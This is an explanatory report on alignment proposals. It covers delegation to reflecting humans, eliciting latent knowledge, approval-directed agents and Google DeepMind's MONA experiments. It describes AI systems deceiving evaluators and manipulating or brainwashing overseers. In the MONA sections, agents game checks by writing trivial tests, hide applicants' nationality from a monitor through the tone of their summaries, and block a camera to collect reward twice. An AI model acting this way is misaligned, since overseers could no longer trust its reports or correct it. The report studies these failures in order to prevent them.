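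But he didn't think the individual judgements had to be difficult. He compared them to deciding what you want to do tomorrow, and then trusting the person you will be tomorrow to decide about the day after. He might not be able to tell whether things were going well for someone in 2030, so he would ask someone in 2029, after someone in 2028 had helped him establish that 2029 was going well. In the easy case, people don't have to reason better as the AI improves, because the AI defends them while they take their time.

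Christiano was less confident that people would use this time well. He thought that even without an alignment problem, it would be hard to become the kind of people we would want to defer to. He imagined that people would choose in advance which influences they wanted to be open to, rather than try to detect every harmful one. But Dai had often pointed out that people's views develop partly through arguments and competition with others, so it may be hard to separate the influences they want from manipulation by someone with a clever AI adviser.

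Christiano's answer works best when the AI can postpone the hard questions. If Ruth's AI is only buying farmland and keeping her healthy, she can take thirty years to learn what the AI already knows about the valley. But suppose a rival offers a permanent treaty tomorrow that would divide the valley and forbid certain uses of it. Either someone has to judge the treaty now, or the AI has to predict how people would judge it after thirty years of thought. If the prediction is vague, Uesato is right that today's judges need help. How much human judgement has to improve therefore depends on how many irreversible choices people face before they are ready to make them.

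### What the AI must answer truthfully

Ruth can choose the version of herself who had dinner only if the AI tells her truthfully who had dinner. Getting an AI to say what it knows, including what its sensors don't show, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano and colleagues introduce it with the example of an AI that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people pick the sequence with the best-looking predicted video. But a thief could replace the diamond with a copy, or put a picture in front of the camera. An AI that correctly predicts the misleading video must in some sense know that the diamond is gone, so people would like to ask it.

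Delegation needs only what Christiano and colleagues call narrow ELK, in which the AI has to answer questions that already make sense to the person and have a clear answer. It doesn't have to explain new concepts or say whether some unfamiliar form of life has moral value. If people believed that miasma causes flu, the AI wouldn't have to teach them about viruses. If things go well, Ruth will be clearly alive and fed, so any doubt about whether she counts as alive would mean that something has already gone wrong.

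The AI does have to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what Ruth sees from the alternatives. Tomorrow's Ruth may look healthy on camera because she is healthy, or because the camera is pointing at a film, an actor has taken her place, or tiny computers are controlling some of her neurons. Ruth doesn't need to know how the trick works, as long as the AI doesn't tell her that nothing unusual happened.

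These questions would still miss some strange events. If Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10 and he says 7, people expect no explanation beyond chance. Christiano and colleagues would accept that answer even if tiny machines in his brain had influenced the choice. If Bob says Paris is the capital of France, people think he says it because he knows it. But the AI mustn't confirm that explanation if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers capitals. The first case matters for the chain because someone could steer a delegate's later conclusions through many events that all look like chance.

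Designs that judge actions also need truthful answers. According to an answer in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a LessWrong discussion from December 2022, ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If the people know everything the AI knows, ordinary training from human feedback is enough. Otherwise, ARC hopes to use ELK to get the key facts about an action's consequences before people rate it. The answer describes the larger aim as giving people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, while the AI preserves their options.

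Another participant worried about people who want to hurt others and would resist any attempt to change that. Delegation doesn't remove this problem, since a cruel person may trust only cruel successors. The reply was that people should decide for themselves when and how AI takes part in their moral thinking, rather than being pushed into it by competitive pressure. Truthful answers make this possible, but people may still choose badly.

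### The 2026 impossibility result

The obvious way to train a truthful AI is to ask it questions that people can check, reward the correct answers and hope that it will also be truthful when they can't check. Christiano and colleagues saw in 2021 that this might produce either of two reporters. One says what the AI believes happened. The other, which they call the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that. In the case of Ruth's dinner, they would answer like this:

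| What happened | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth ate | Ruth eating | She ate | She ate |
| Ruth missed a meal | An empty table | She missed a meal | She missed a meal |
| Ruth missed a meal | A forged video of her eating | She missed a meal | She ate |

If the training contains only cases like the first two, both reporters get a perfect score. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

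They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what. The diagram also marks the AI's decision (here, its answer) and the reward. A variable is observable for someone if they have direct access to it when they decide, and latent otherwise. The AI's trainers can base its reward only on variables they observe. If Ruth's meal is latent for them, they have to reward the answer that matches their best guess about it.

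An answer is honest if the AI considers no other answer more probable. Writing *x* for everything the AI observes and Pr_A for its own beliefs, an honest answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* satisfies

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid x) \ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y' \mid x)\quad \text{for every alternative } y'$$

Honesty in this sense doesn't guarantee truth, because the AI may be wrong about the world. An agent is "robustly capable" on a set of probability distributions over the variables if it gets the highest expected reward under every one of them. One distribution might describe a week with normal cameras, and another a week with forged videos.

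The main theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Training covers some of the possible situations, but not all of them.
2. The reward matches the evaluator's best guess about the right answer.
3. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations, but does make a mistake in at least one other.
4. The training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, which means that, for all its developers know, it could produce any of them.

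Training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which says what the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a goal that rewards the answer most probably true with a goal that rewards agreeing with the evaluator. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same behaviour is best for both goals there. An agent that always pursues the second goal therefore looks perfect in training, but gives a false answer the first time the evaluator is wrong.

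The problem is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, because it gets more reward for repeating those mistakes than for correcting them. This second theorem holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, provided that different circumstances call for different answers and that the answer affects nothing else that determines the reward.

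Both results are more worrying because Friedl and colleagues make the developers' task easier by assuming that the AI and the people think in terms of the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. Christiano and colleagues had concentrated on the harder case, in which the AI's concepts differ from people's and someone has to find out which parts of its model correspond to a diamond or a meal.

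But the main theorem shows only that the wrong agent may result, not that ELK is impossible in general, and it gives no probability. It also depends heavily on its fourth assumption. The theorem wouldn't apply if developers knew that their method favoured honest agents over simulators that got the same reward. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But the theorem doesn't rule out a strategy that uses the same feedback and has a known bias towards honesty.

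Christiano and colleagues had looked for such a bias. For example, they considered penalising a reporter for taking a long time to answer, hoping that translating what the AI already knows would be quicker than simulating a person's reasoning. They found that this gave honest reporters a real advantage but didn't solve the problem by itself. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50 percent. Developers could also look inside the AI for evidence of what it believes, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

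In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes training predictors that understand the world but, like the laws of physics, have no goals or preferences about what happens in it. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to such systems. A predictor can learn the wrong rule for answering questions without having goals. If its training meets the four assumptions, it too may learn to say what an evaluator would believe.

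A simulator is more dangerous to Ruth than an occasional bad choice. If she delegates to someone foolish on Monday, a later delegate may notice and choose more carefully. But all the delegates get their facts from the same AI. If it tells Ruth that tomorrow's version of her has eaten whenever a video would convince her that this is true, it can mislead H₁ about H₂ in the same way, and H₂ about H₃.

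## How can an AI exploit each kind of judgement?

Truthful answers would stop an AI from hiding facts from the reflector, but not from changing what the reflector wants. An AI can raise its score by doing better work or by making whoever gives the score easier to please. Its incentive to do the latter depends on who gives the score and when.

### The paperclip advertisement

One way to judge a future is to ask the people who live in it, since they know it much better than anyone today. But their judgement can be manipulated, as Christiano and colleagues show with the example of a ten-second advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible chooses the advertisement very carefully, and you watch it. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful, and you spend your time making them. If your considered opinion defines a good outcome, this outcome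 was good, and the AI should have helped bring it about.

You could look back over those five years of thinking and find nothing wrong. The delegation scheme's narrow questions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because you would attribute the choice of advertisement to chance. Christiano and colleagues' most exotic example is a virus that has almost no visible effect in the short term but completely changes what you value in the long term.

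Your own AI might do the same thing. Its job is to gather resources for you, which could mean making money in a competitive economy, but turning you into someone who is delighted with very little might be much easier.

### Judges from another world

The first remedy is decoupled judgement, in which the person who evaluates a world is not one of the people living in it. Making the inhabitants easy to satisfy therefore doesn't raise their world's score, because they don't evaluate it. Christiano and colleagues credit the general idea to Everitt's 2018 work on "decoupled RL" (reinforcement learning, or training by reward).

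It matters where the outside judge comes from. Suppose Ruth's AI can either build up savings for her (plan A) or talk her into being content with nothing and despising people who save (plan B).

| Who judges | Score for plan A | Score for plan B |
|---|---|---|
| The Ruth who lives in each world | 80 | 99 |
| The Ruth from the other world | 5 | 10 |
| A Ruth whom neither plan has affected | 80 | 10 |

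In the first row, the AI prefers plan B because Ruth ends up so pleased with it. Swapping the judges removes that advantage, and plan B falls from 99 to 10. But plan B still wins, because the Ruth changed by plan B gives plan A only 5. An AI can therefore gain by lowering a judge's opinion of the alternatives, as well as by raising her opinion of her own life. The third row avoids both problems by using one judge whom none of the options has influenced.

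That judge depends on the AI to describe both worlds truthfully, so decoupling still requires eliciting latent knowledge. Her preferences may also differ from those of everyone in the worlds she judges. Christiano and colleagues call this a serious complication, though they think the basic idea can probably work.

### Averaging over worlds that looked equally good

Decoupling works only if the manipulation hasn't reached the judge. If you see the advertisement on Monday, asking you about someone else's world on Tuesday doesn't help, because the advertisement has already influenced your judgement.

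The second remedy uses the fact that you had no strong preference between advertisements before you saw one. You could have watched any of a thousand, and you would have been equally willing to hand your decisions to any of the thousand people you might have become. Almost all of those people think a world full of paperclips is a bad idea. Only the one who saw the marketer's advertisement disagrees. So the scheme averages their verdicts:

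$$\bar{U}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(w)$$

$U_i(w)$ is the score that the version of you who saw advertisement *i* would give world *w*. If 999 versions give the paperclip world 5 out of 100 and one gives it 95, the average is 5.09.

You don't have to know how the advertisement worked, or even that anyone manipulated you. Christiano and colleagues rely on subtle manipulation being rare by default, because it happens only when someone chooses their actions very carefully. They call averaging their best guess and say that making it precise involves "a ton of complications".

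It can be hard to decide which worlds to average over. If your own AI is choosing the advertisement, it is already comparing the alternatives. If an outside marketer is choosing, the AI has to work out who you would have become if the marketer had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether an AI could do this, even with a solution to narrow ELK. The AI may also be less capable than the marketer, so it might know in a general way that someone is trying to influence you without being able to list the advertisements the marketer considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that general reasoning would still be enough to estimate how you would otherwise have turned out, and call this "plausible but far from certain".

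The result also depends on how common manipulation is among your possible selves. For example, if paperclip enthusiasts have bought every advertising slot, most of those selves will like paperclips.

Averaging can go wrong even without an enemy. Christiano and colleagues' own counterexample is the atmosphere that slowly drives people mad. Suppose the AI considers a hundred slightly different mixtures of gases, and people stay sane in only five of them. The other 95 cause no obvious trouble at first, so all hundred look equally good in advance. The average then favours the verdict of the people who went mad. The sane people are a small minority with unusual opinions, like the person who saw the paperclip advertisement. Averaging can't distinguish unusual conditions that corrupt people's thinking from unusual conditions that make good thinking possible.

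Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the average stand only until someone has a good argument against it. One argument is that a particular situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. They avoid favouring whatever would have happened by default, because the default may already include someone else's manipulation. The argument from adaptation works well for air, since we know what people have always breathed, but it would be much harder to apply to a society in which everyone talks to an AI adviser all day, because no earlier society closely resembles it.

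### Can an AI influence people who don't exist?

Wei Dai objected that the AI might influence the reflector's output in Christiano's 2012 proposal, even though the people inside T, the idealised computer, are only a mathematical definition and so seem safe from advertisements. These people can simulate the Earth, so their conclusions can depend on how the AI behaves. An AI that understood this might act in whatever way would lead them to choose something easy to maximise. After further thought, Dai considered this a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of answer the reflector gives.

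As an example of the danger, suppose the AI paints a message on the wall of the dam, addressed to the people in T and more persuasive than anything anyone has ever written. Nobody in the valley pays much attention to it, but the people in T read it when they simulate the valley to see how things are going.

Another commenter replied that the AI has no control over people who don't listen to it. The people in T have to stop the AI from talking its way in, the reverse of the escape from a sealed computer that researchers often worry about. They should begin without taking any input from outside, and they shouldn't run this AI, or any other dangerous AI, inside T.

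The people in T can't ignore the AI forever, though, because if nothing it does affects the number they output, it has no reason to do anything useful. Christiano answered that they would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because letting it in is how they control it. The other commenter said the AI is supposed to control the number but not the people who decide how to calculate it.

The order of events can keep the two separate. Before looking at the Earth, the people in T could agree on a rule, such as 100 if the town stays dry and 0 if it floods. The message on the dam can't change the rule when they look, so the AI can raise the number only by keeping the town dry. But they would have to write the rule without seeing what the AI does. If they left something out and wanted to revise the rule after looking, the message could influence the revision. Dai understood Christiano to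 think that they might eventually choose to relax this separation anyway, once they knew enough to do it safely.

The same risk applies to a hypothetical Hugh who judges actions. Christiano suggested letting Hugh study the reasoning behind Arthur's proposals, which would help him notice reckless ones. But Arthur also produces this reasoning, and it could contain something that changes Hugh's mind for bad reasons.

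### Asking the overseer who exists now

Judging actions beforehand is a simpler way to protect against manipulation. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares this approach with an older solution to a similar problem, and Byrnes restated the comparison in 2026.

Suppose an AI tries to get the highest possible score from software that evaluates its results. It can rewrite the software to give everything full marks, a form of cheating called wireheading. The solution is to have the current software score each plan before the AI carries it out. The plan to rewrite the software would then get a very low score, because it accomplishes nothing else.

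*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the human example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it. He might be quite satisfied with the results if he took it, but he would be choosing before the pill changed what he wanted.

Demski calls the software version the "easy problem of wireheading". In the hard version, a person gives the score, so the AI can manipulate or deceive the person instead of rewriting a program. Approval-directed agents use the same solution as before. The current Hugh rates the plan to brainwash him, and he rates it very low, no matter how enthusiastic he would be afterwards.

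Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest, partly because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would be impressed. But Alex imagines Hugh's reaction while still considering the trick, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. Byrnes accepts that Alex might go ahead anyway. He doesn't yet know whether an AI built on this principle would be safe.

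The protection also depends on what "Hugh's rating" means. In the version of Arthur that learns from examples, approval means whatever Hugh will enter later, and Hugh may have changed by then. A reader of Christiano's essay asked whether this Arthur would show Hugh an argument that turned him into someone who approved of everything. Christiano answered by separating four ratings, to which the numbers here are an addition:

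| | Rating for leaving Hugh alone | Rating for manipulating Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the manipulation | 0 | 1 |

An AI that maximizes its rating will manipulate Hugh, because he would rate it 1 after being manipulated and only 0.9 if left alone. If the AI instead uses only the present Hugh's ratings, it will leave him alone, because he rates that 0.9 and manipulation 0.1.

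The Arthur that learns from examples estimates the probability *p* that it will manipulate Hugh, and uses that to predict who will be giving the ratings. It expects a rating of 0.9(1 − *p*) for leaving him alone and 0.1(1 − *p*) + *p* for manipulating him. The second is higher when *p* is above 4/9, or about 44 percent, so Arthur manipulates Hugh if it already expects to and otherwise leaves him alone. Christiano found it hard to say which would happen in practice.

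Christiano still thought this was better than ordinary reward-seeking, because Arthur gains nothing from raising all of Hugh's ratings equally. If one action makes Hugh add 0.2 to every rating, but Hugh always rates another action 0.1 higher, Arthur takes the other action. For stronger protection, Christiano would keep each action too small to carry out a whole attack, and define approval as the rating Hugh would give the action if it didn't happen. This definition applies decoupled judgement to an action instead of a world.

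### Actions that the overseer misunderstands

Hugh can make mistakes even when nobody has manipulated him. Christiano acknowledges on Arbital that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an AI trying to maximise his approval might find those actions and take them.

How often this happens depends on how widely Arthur searches. Suppose one in every thousand possible ways of operating the reservoir is a complicated sequence of valve movements that would damage the dam but looks excellent to Hugh. If Arthur considers ten options chosen at random, it has a 1 percent chance of finding such a sequence. With a thousand options the chance is 63 percent, and with ten thousand it is almost certain. This can happen even if Arthur doesn't want to deceive anyone, because it picks the option with the highest rating, and in a large enough search that rating may be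 a mistake, as in the search that finds siren worlds. Ryan Carey raised a similar objection to act-based agents in general. Actions close to what people normally do may be fairly safe, but an AI that optimises instead of sampling from normal behaviour is likely to choose extreme ones.

The description of an action can also manipulate the person judging it. One commenter imagined putting a copy of Hugh in a simulated room, where he reads about each possible sequence of actions and turns a dial to show how much he approves. A search through all the sequences would find one that brainwashes him as he reads about it. The reply was that this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences. The sequence might also do nothing terrible when Arthur carries it out, since its unusual effect is on the person reading the description. But Hugh would have approved of it because he was brainwashed, so nobody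 would have sensibly judged what it does in the world.

Even small, ordinary biases in the ratings matter. Another commenter pointed out that if a good quality such as accuracy doesn't always earn the most approval, an approval-directed agent has an incentive to drop it. If Hugh prefers confident forecasts, Arthur may learn to tell him that the storm will miss, even when Arthur's own estimate is a 40 percent chance that it will arrive.

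Christiano's defence is to apply approval to Arthur's thinking as well. If Arthur chose each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of it, Arthur wouldn't look for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search. A commenter doubted that this removes the errors, since Hugh could misunderstand a step of reasoning as easily as an action. The reply was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the proposals. Even then, a long enough search will find something he gets wrong. Approval of the internal steps can make deliberate exploitation less likely, but it doesn't protect Hugh from proposals that mislead him by accident.

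Arthur could also ask the real Hugh. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an AI that learns its values from people can abuse such questions. Before it asks its programmer "Should I do action A?", it can predict the answer. If it already has some reason to want a yes, it may avoid asking, or word the question so that it expects a yes. Telling the AI to have no preferences until it has learned the right ones doesn't work, because it would then have no motive to learn anything. Approval-direction partly solves this problem, because wording a question is itself an action, and Hugh would disapprove of a slanted question if he noticed the slant.

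### When the model of Hugh isn't Hugh

Since Hugh can't rate billions of plans himself, Arthur uses a learned model of him. Arthur therefore rejects the plan to brainwash Hugh only if the model rates it poorly, as Hugh would. Demski listed how to trust such a model as one of the two main problems with approval-directed agents.

Demski uses bridge-building to show how a model can learn the wrong thing from good examples. Suppose designers train an AI to recognise successful bridge-building from camera images. It could earn a high score by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. The designers could add such videos to the training examples and label them as failures, but they can't think of every trick in advance.

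The designers might do better to let the AI build a model of the physical world first, and then teach it which physical situations contain a bridge. A video would no longer fool it, because its model would contain a screen where the bridge should be. But because people supplied the labels, the rule "a situation that people labelled as a bridge during my training" fits every example at least as well as the intended rule. The designers can't rule it out with another labelled example, because it will fit whatever label they choose.

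A model of Hugh could go wrong in the same way. It might learn to predict the numbers in the ratings file rather than what Hugh thinks. The two match throughout training, but they differ if Arthur finds an action that changes the file.

Demski suggests also asking people to judge invented examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. Under the unwanted rule, those worlds contain no bridges, though people say that they do. But the AI has to describe these situations in terms people can understand, which Demski considers a large problem of its own.

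Researchers still disagree about how this applies to current systems. A participant in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that nobody knows whether a preference Claude appears to express in conversation is about the world or only about its own inputs. Good behaviour in familiar situations can't settle this, because we would expect it in either case.

### Does approval fail gracefully?

Christiano argues on Arbital that mistakes in an approval-directed design are likely to be mild. Suppose Hugh, the human overseer, feels apathetic and rates everything superficially. Arthur, the approval-directed AI, would only become careless, and people would soon notice unless Hugh had deliberately approved of hiding the problem. An AI with a badly specified goal would instead pursue that goal energetically and hide the problem from its users.

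Christiano thinks this could fail badly if the designers accidentally define the wrong overseer, and that overseer is intelligent and has its own aims. It would approve only of actions that looked reasonable to the real Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice and replace it. Arthur would then behave well until the wrong overseer no longer needed Hugh's trust. Christiano doubts that a failed attempt to describe Hugh would happen to describe another mind as capable as Hugh. He is more worried about learning from examples, where an intruder might enter false ratings, or the simplest explanation of the ratings might be a program that imitates Hugh to influence Arthur.

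Christiano also argues that an AI can be wrong about people in many ways and still behave acceptably. You only need "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that Hugh wouldn't approve of being killed. With a roughly correct model of Hugh, Arthur would know to ask him what to do and not to manipulate him, and Hugh could then correct the remaining mistakes. Christiano compares good enough behaviour to a huge crater with the right behaviour at its centre, so the designers only have to land somewhere inside it.

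Yudkowsky objected that a predictor of approval might learn a rule that works in ordinary cases but fails badly in unusual ones. Many of Hugh's ratings would fit the rule that he approves of whatever maximises expected utility, for some definition of utility. A learning system might well adopt this rule because it is compact. But the rule's definition of utility, starting beliefs or decision theory would differ slightly from Hugh's, so the system could recommend something terrible in an unusual case.

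His example is Pascal's mugging, in which someone makes an absurd threat with stakes so enormous that even a tiny chance that it is true seems to outweigh everything else. Suppose a stranger writes to the reservoir that 10²⁴ people in a hidden world will drown unless the gates open tonight. The AI gives this a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so opening the gates would save an expected 10⁹ lives, far more than the population of the valley. Hugh would delete the message. A predictor that had learned "Hugh approves of saving the most lives on average" would open the gates and flood the town. Training would not have revealed the difference, because the rule matches Hugh's judgements about ordinary storms.

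A participant in a related discussion described how a system that predicts people might develop this kind of fault. The system might predict someone's plans by guessing what they want and then working out how to get it. If it is excellent at planning but mediocre at guessing what people want, it could do well in training and later produce a very effective plan for the wrong goal.

Christiano found Yudkowsky's objection unconvincing. He argued that opening the gates would be an objectively bad prediction of what Hugh wants, and would look comically bad to a person. He thought the question was how hard it would be for the AI to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He knew of no compelling example of such a trap for act-based agents, and said that Pascal's mugging didn't seem to come up for them. He felt just as confident about existing machine learning systems, so he wasn't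 relying on a superintelligent predictor.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this at more length under Yudkowsky's page. Yudkowsky uses the term "reflectively consistent degree of freedom" for a feature that could take different forms, where a self-modifying AI would keep whichever form it started with. A paperclip maximiser wants to go on maximising paperclips, and an AI with a strange attitude to tiny probabilities may see nothing wrong with that attitude. Such faults don't disappear as the AI improves itself. Christiano agreed, but said that designers could build an AI that defers to people about these features, since they already need it to defer to people about values and the same techniques should work for both.

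Yudkowsky replied that the AI has to predict those people correctly to defer to them, so the original problem might remain in the predictor. He argued that early systems wouldn't be clever enough to predict people reliably in every case, and that their designers couldn't safely make them much cleverer before trusting them. He also thought Christiano was assuming a working system for correcting the AI, when some mistakes could kill everyone before that system could respond.

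Pascal's mugging is probably no longer a good test, because people have written so much about it that a language model could easily learn that Hugh would refuse. That supports Christiano's view of how a good predictor treats a familiar trap, but it is weak evidence about traps that nobody has described. His argument about graceful failure works well when Hugh is lazy or Arthur knows it is unsure. If Arthur is confidently wrong, the failure is mild only if someone can undo the action or a fixed rule makes Arthur ask first.

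### Steps that nobody added up

Arthur could also cause harm through a series of actions that Hugh approved one at a time. Christiano expects the steps to add up to something that a consistent Hugh would approve of, but in the discussion of his essay he said his largest concern was whether they would. He thought combining approved steps might be less reliable than building a large goal out of smaller ones.

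A system made of many approved parts may also make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. Christiano considers this an advantage because it lets the system become more capable than its overseer. But it also means Hugh may never have judged what the parts do together.

The following example is original to this report. A hundred Arthurs each control the pump of a different farm on the same river. Each farm gains 1 if its pump runs. Damage to the river grows faster than the number of pumps running: *n* pumps do *n*²/50 of damage. Hugh considers each proposal to run a pump as if the other pumps were off. He sees a gain of 1 and damage of 0.02, so he approves all hundred. Together the farms gain 100 and do 200 of damage. Hugh would have rejected a single proposal to run every pump, but each proposal covered only one.

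Better information would help. If Hugh knew how many pumps were already running, he would see that the 26th adds 51/50 = 1.02 in damage and would stop at 25, for a total of 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. The same mistake can happen with a single Arthur that releases a little water every evening, if Hugh rates each release without considering the others. But information wouldn't help if Hugh's preferences were circular. If he preferred half-open gates to shut ones, open gates to half-open ones, and shut gates to open ones, Arthur could keep moving the gates all night with Hugh's approval.

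Nobody in these examples is aiming for the bad result. Arthur chooses each action for its own rating, so it has no reason to steer towards a combined result that Hugh would reject. Someone else might, such as an adviser who decides which proposals reach Hugh and in what order. Some steps also matter far more than others. If Hugh approves handing over his job, the new overseer rates everything after that. One commenter worried about a manipulator who persuades Hugh to do this once, and thought it much more likely than one who influences every decision.

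If Hugh rates only each day's actions, he may never consider their combined effect. He could also rate the whole week's plan, but Christiano wanted actions to be too small to contain a complete plan for seizing control, and a week's plan could hide one. Christiano thought this form of the problem would be easier, because people can watch a plan unfold and take other precautions.

### Rating after the event

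Judging actions loses its main protection against manipulation if Hugh waits to see the results before he judges. If Arthur acts on Monday and Hugh rates the action on Friday, Arthur has four days to change Hugh's mind, and anything that makes Hugh easier to please by Friday improves the rating. Uesato made this comparison in response to the ELK report. If people choose the futures that look best in hindsight, they will tend to pick ones in which someone has manipulated them into being satisfied.

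The same incentive can return even when people judge in advance, if the present Hugh can't understand a predicted future and relies on a report its inhabitants will write about it.

Hindsight is harmful here only because the action has influenced the person who gives the rating. After Arthur opens the gates, Hugh could still give a decoupled rating of what would have happened if they had stayed shut. A copy of Hugh whom the action never affected could also read an accurate account of the results and rate the action itself. Both are harder to arrange than asking the affected person whether things went well. AI developers often use the easier method because results are simpler to check than proposals, and models trained this way sometimes learn to game the check.

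## What do experiments show about judging actions beforehand?

No experiment has used an idealised reflector, because nobody can give a person centuries to think. The judges in these studies are ordinary people, language models or formulas written by programmers. The results therefore show how AI systems behave when their scores come from ratings of actions or from later events, but little about what anyone would conclude after long reflection.

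The most direct evidence comes from MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a Google DeepMind training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). MONA builds on Christiano's approval-directed agents. Christiano's example agent, Arthur, predicts the rating of its overseer, Hugh, every time it acts, whereas a MONA agent receives ratings during training and learns which kinds of action earn them.

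### Cutting the link between steps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that brings the most reward now and later combined:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

MONA drops the later rewards and adds a rating:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step *i*, π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, *T* is the last step, and γ makes distant rewards count for less. In the second formula, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The training is myopic because it optimizes only one step ahead, but the overseer looks as far ahead as they can, which makes the approval non-myopic.

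A MONA agent can still learn to carry out a long plan if the overseer understands why each step is useful. But it has no incentive to learn a step whose only benefit is to make cheating easier later. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a simple causal model of the two methods. In the same model, the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever is rating it now.

### Writing tests for your own homework

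In the first of Farquhar and colleagues' three test settings, a language model received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another language model rated the tests for validity and correctness. The first model then wrote a program, and the model's score depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. The researchers kept a separate set of good tests to check whether the programs worked.

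With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. In one problem, where it had to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over the whole experiment, the ordinary agent earned more reward in training but did worse on the separate tests.

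Suppose the grader gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the program passes 60 percent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The first step counts for a tenth as much as the second, so thorough tests earn a total of 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and trivial ones earn 0.08 + 1 = 1.08. Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests. Under MONA, only the grader's score matters in the first step (0.09 versus 0.08), so the agent learns to write thorough tests.

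The example seems to work because the grader slightly prefers thorough tests. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, who helped to develop MONA, what would stop a MONA agent from writing trivial tests if the grader lacked that preference, since trivial tests can be perfectly correct. Lindner answered that the grader's instructions mentioned only correctness, but that it probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, as a person would. The team had not tried a grader that rewarded correctness alone. The grader didn't have to recognise the cheating, but it probably had to score ten copies of one test slightly lower than a varied set.

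### Loans and a blocked camera

The second setting used invented loan applications. The agent first summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A language model monitored the summaries and penalised any hint of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, and comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. The reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

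The MONA agent reached about this level. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, and the monitor rarely objected to either. The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the agent wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When it listed her as English, with the same figures, the agent wrote that she had "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality on the applications while keeping the right answers the same greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's.

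In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid its use of nationality. The researchers suspect earlier training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so hiding it was easier to learn. An overseer therefore can't assume that an AI will reveal its reasons just because nobody punishes it for doing so.

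The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the game would end when the camera detected it going in. But if the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. The overseer was a formula calculated from a program that played the game as the designers intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data DeepMind released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of games and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

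Farquhar and colleagues also started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training taught it to stop. This matters because an agent that doesn't cheat may simply never have tried cheating.

In the main experiments in all three settings, both agents received the same ratings and rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. These comparisons therefore show the effect of not counting later rewards, but not whether a rating made before the result is better than one made afterwards.

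### What the agent gives up

A MONA agent will usually earn less of the reward that its designers measure, because its training doesn't aim at the total. How much it loses depends on the overseer's foresight. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent would then do at least as well as the expert in every situation:

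$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ \ge\ V_{\text{expert}}(s)$$

With MONA, the agent can do better than its expert overseer because it chooses the best-rated action, which may not be the one the expert would have taken. If the expert already plays perfectly, so does the agent. The theorem doesn't establish how much the agent improves on the expert.

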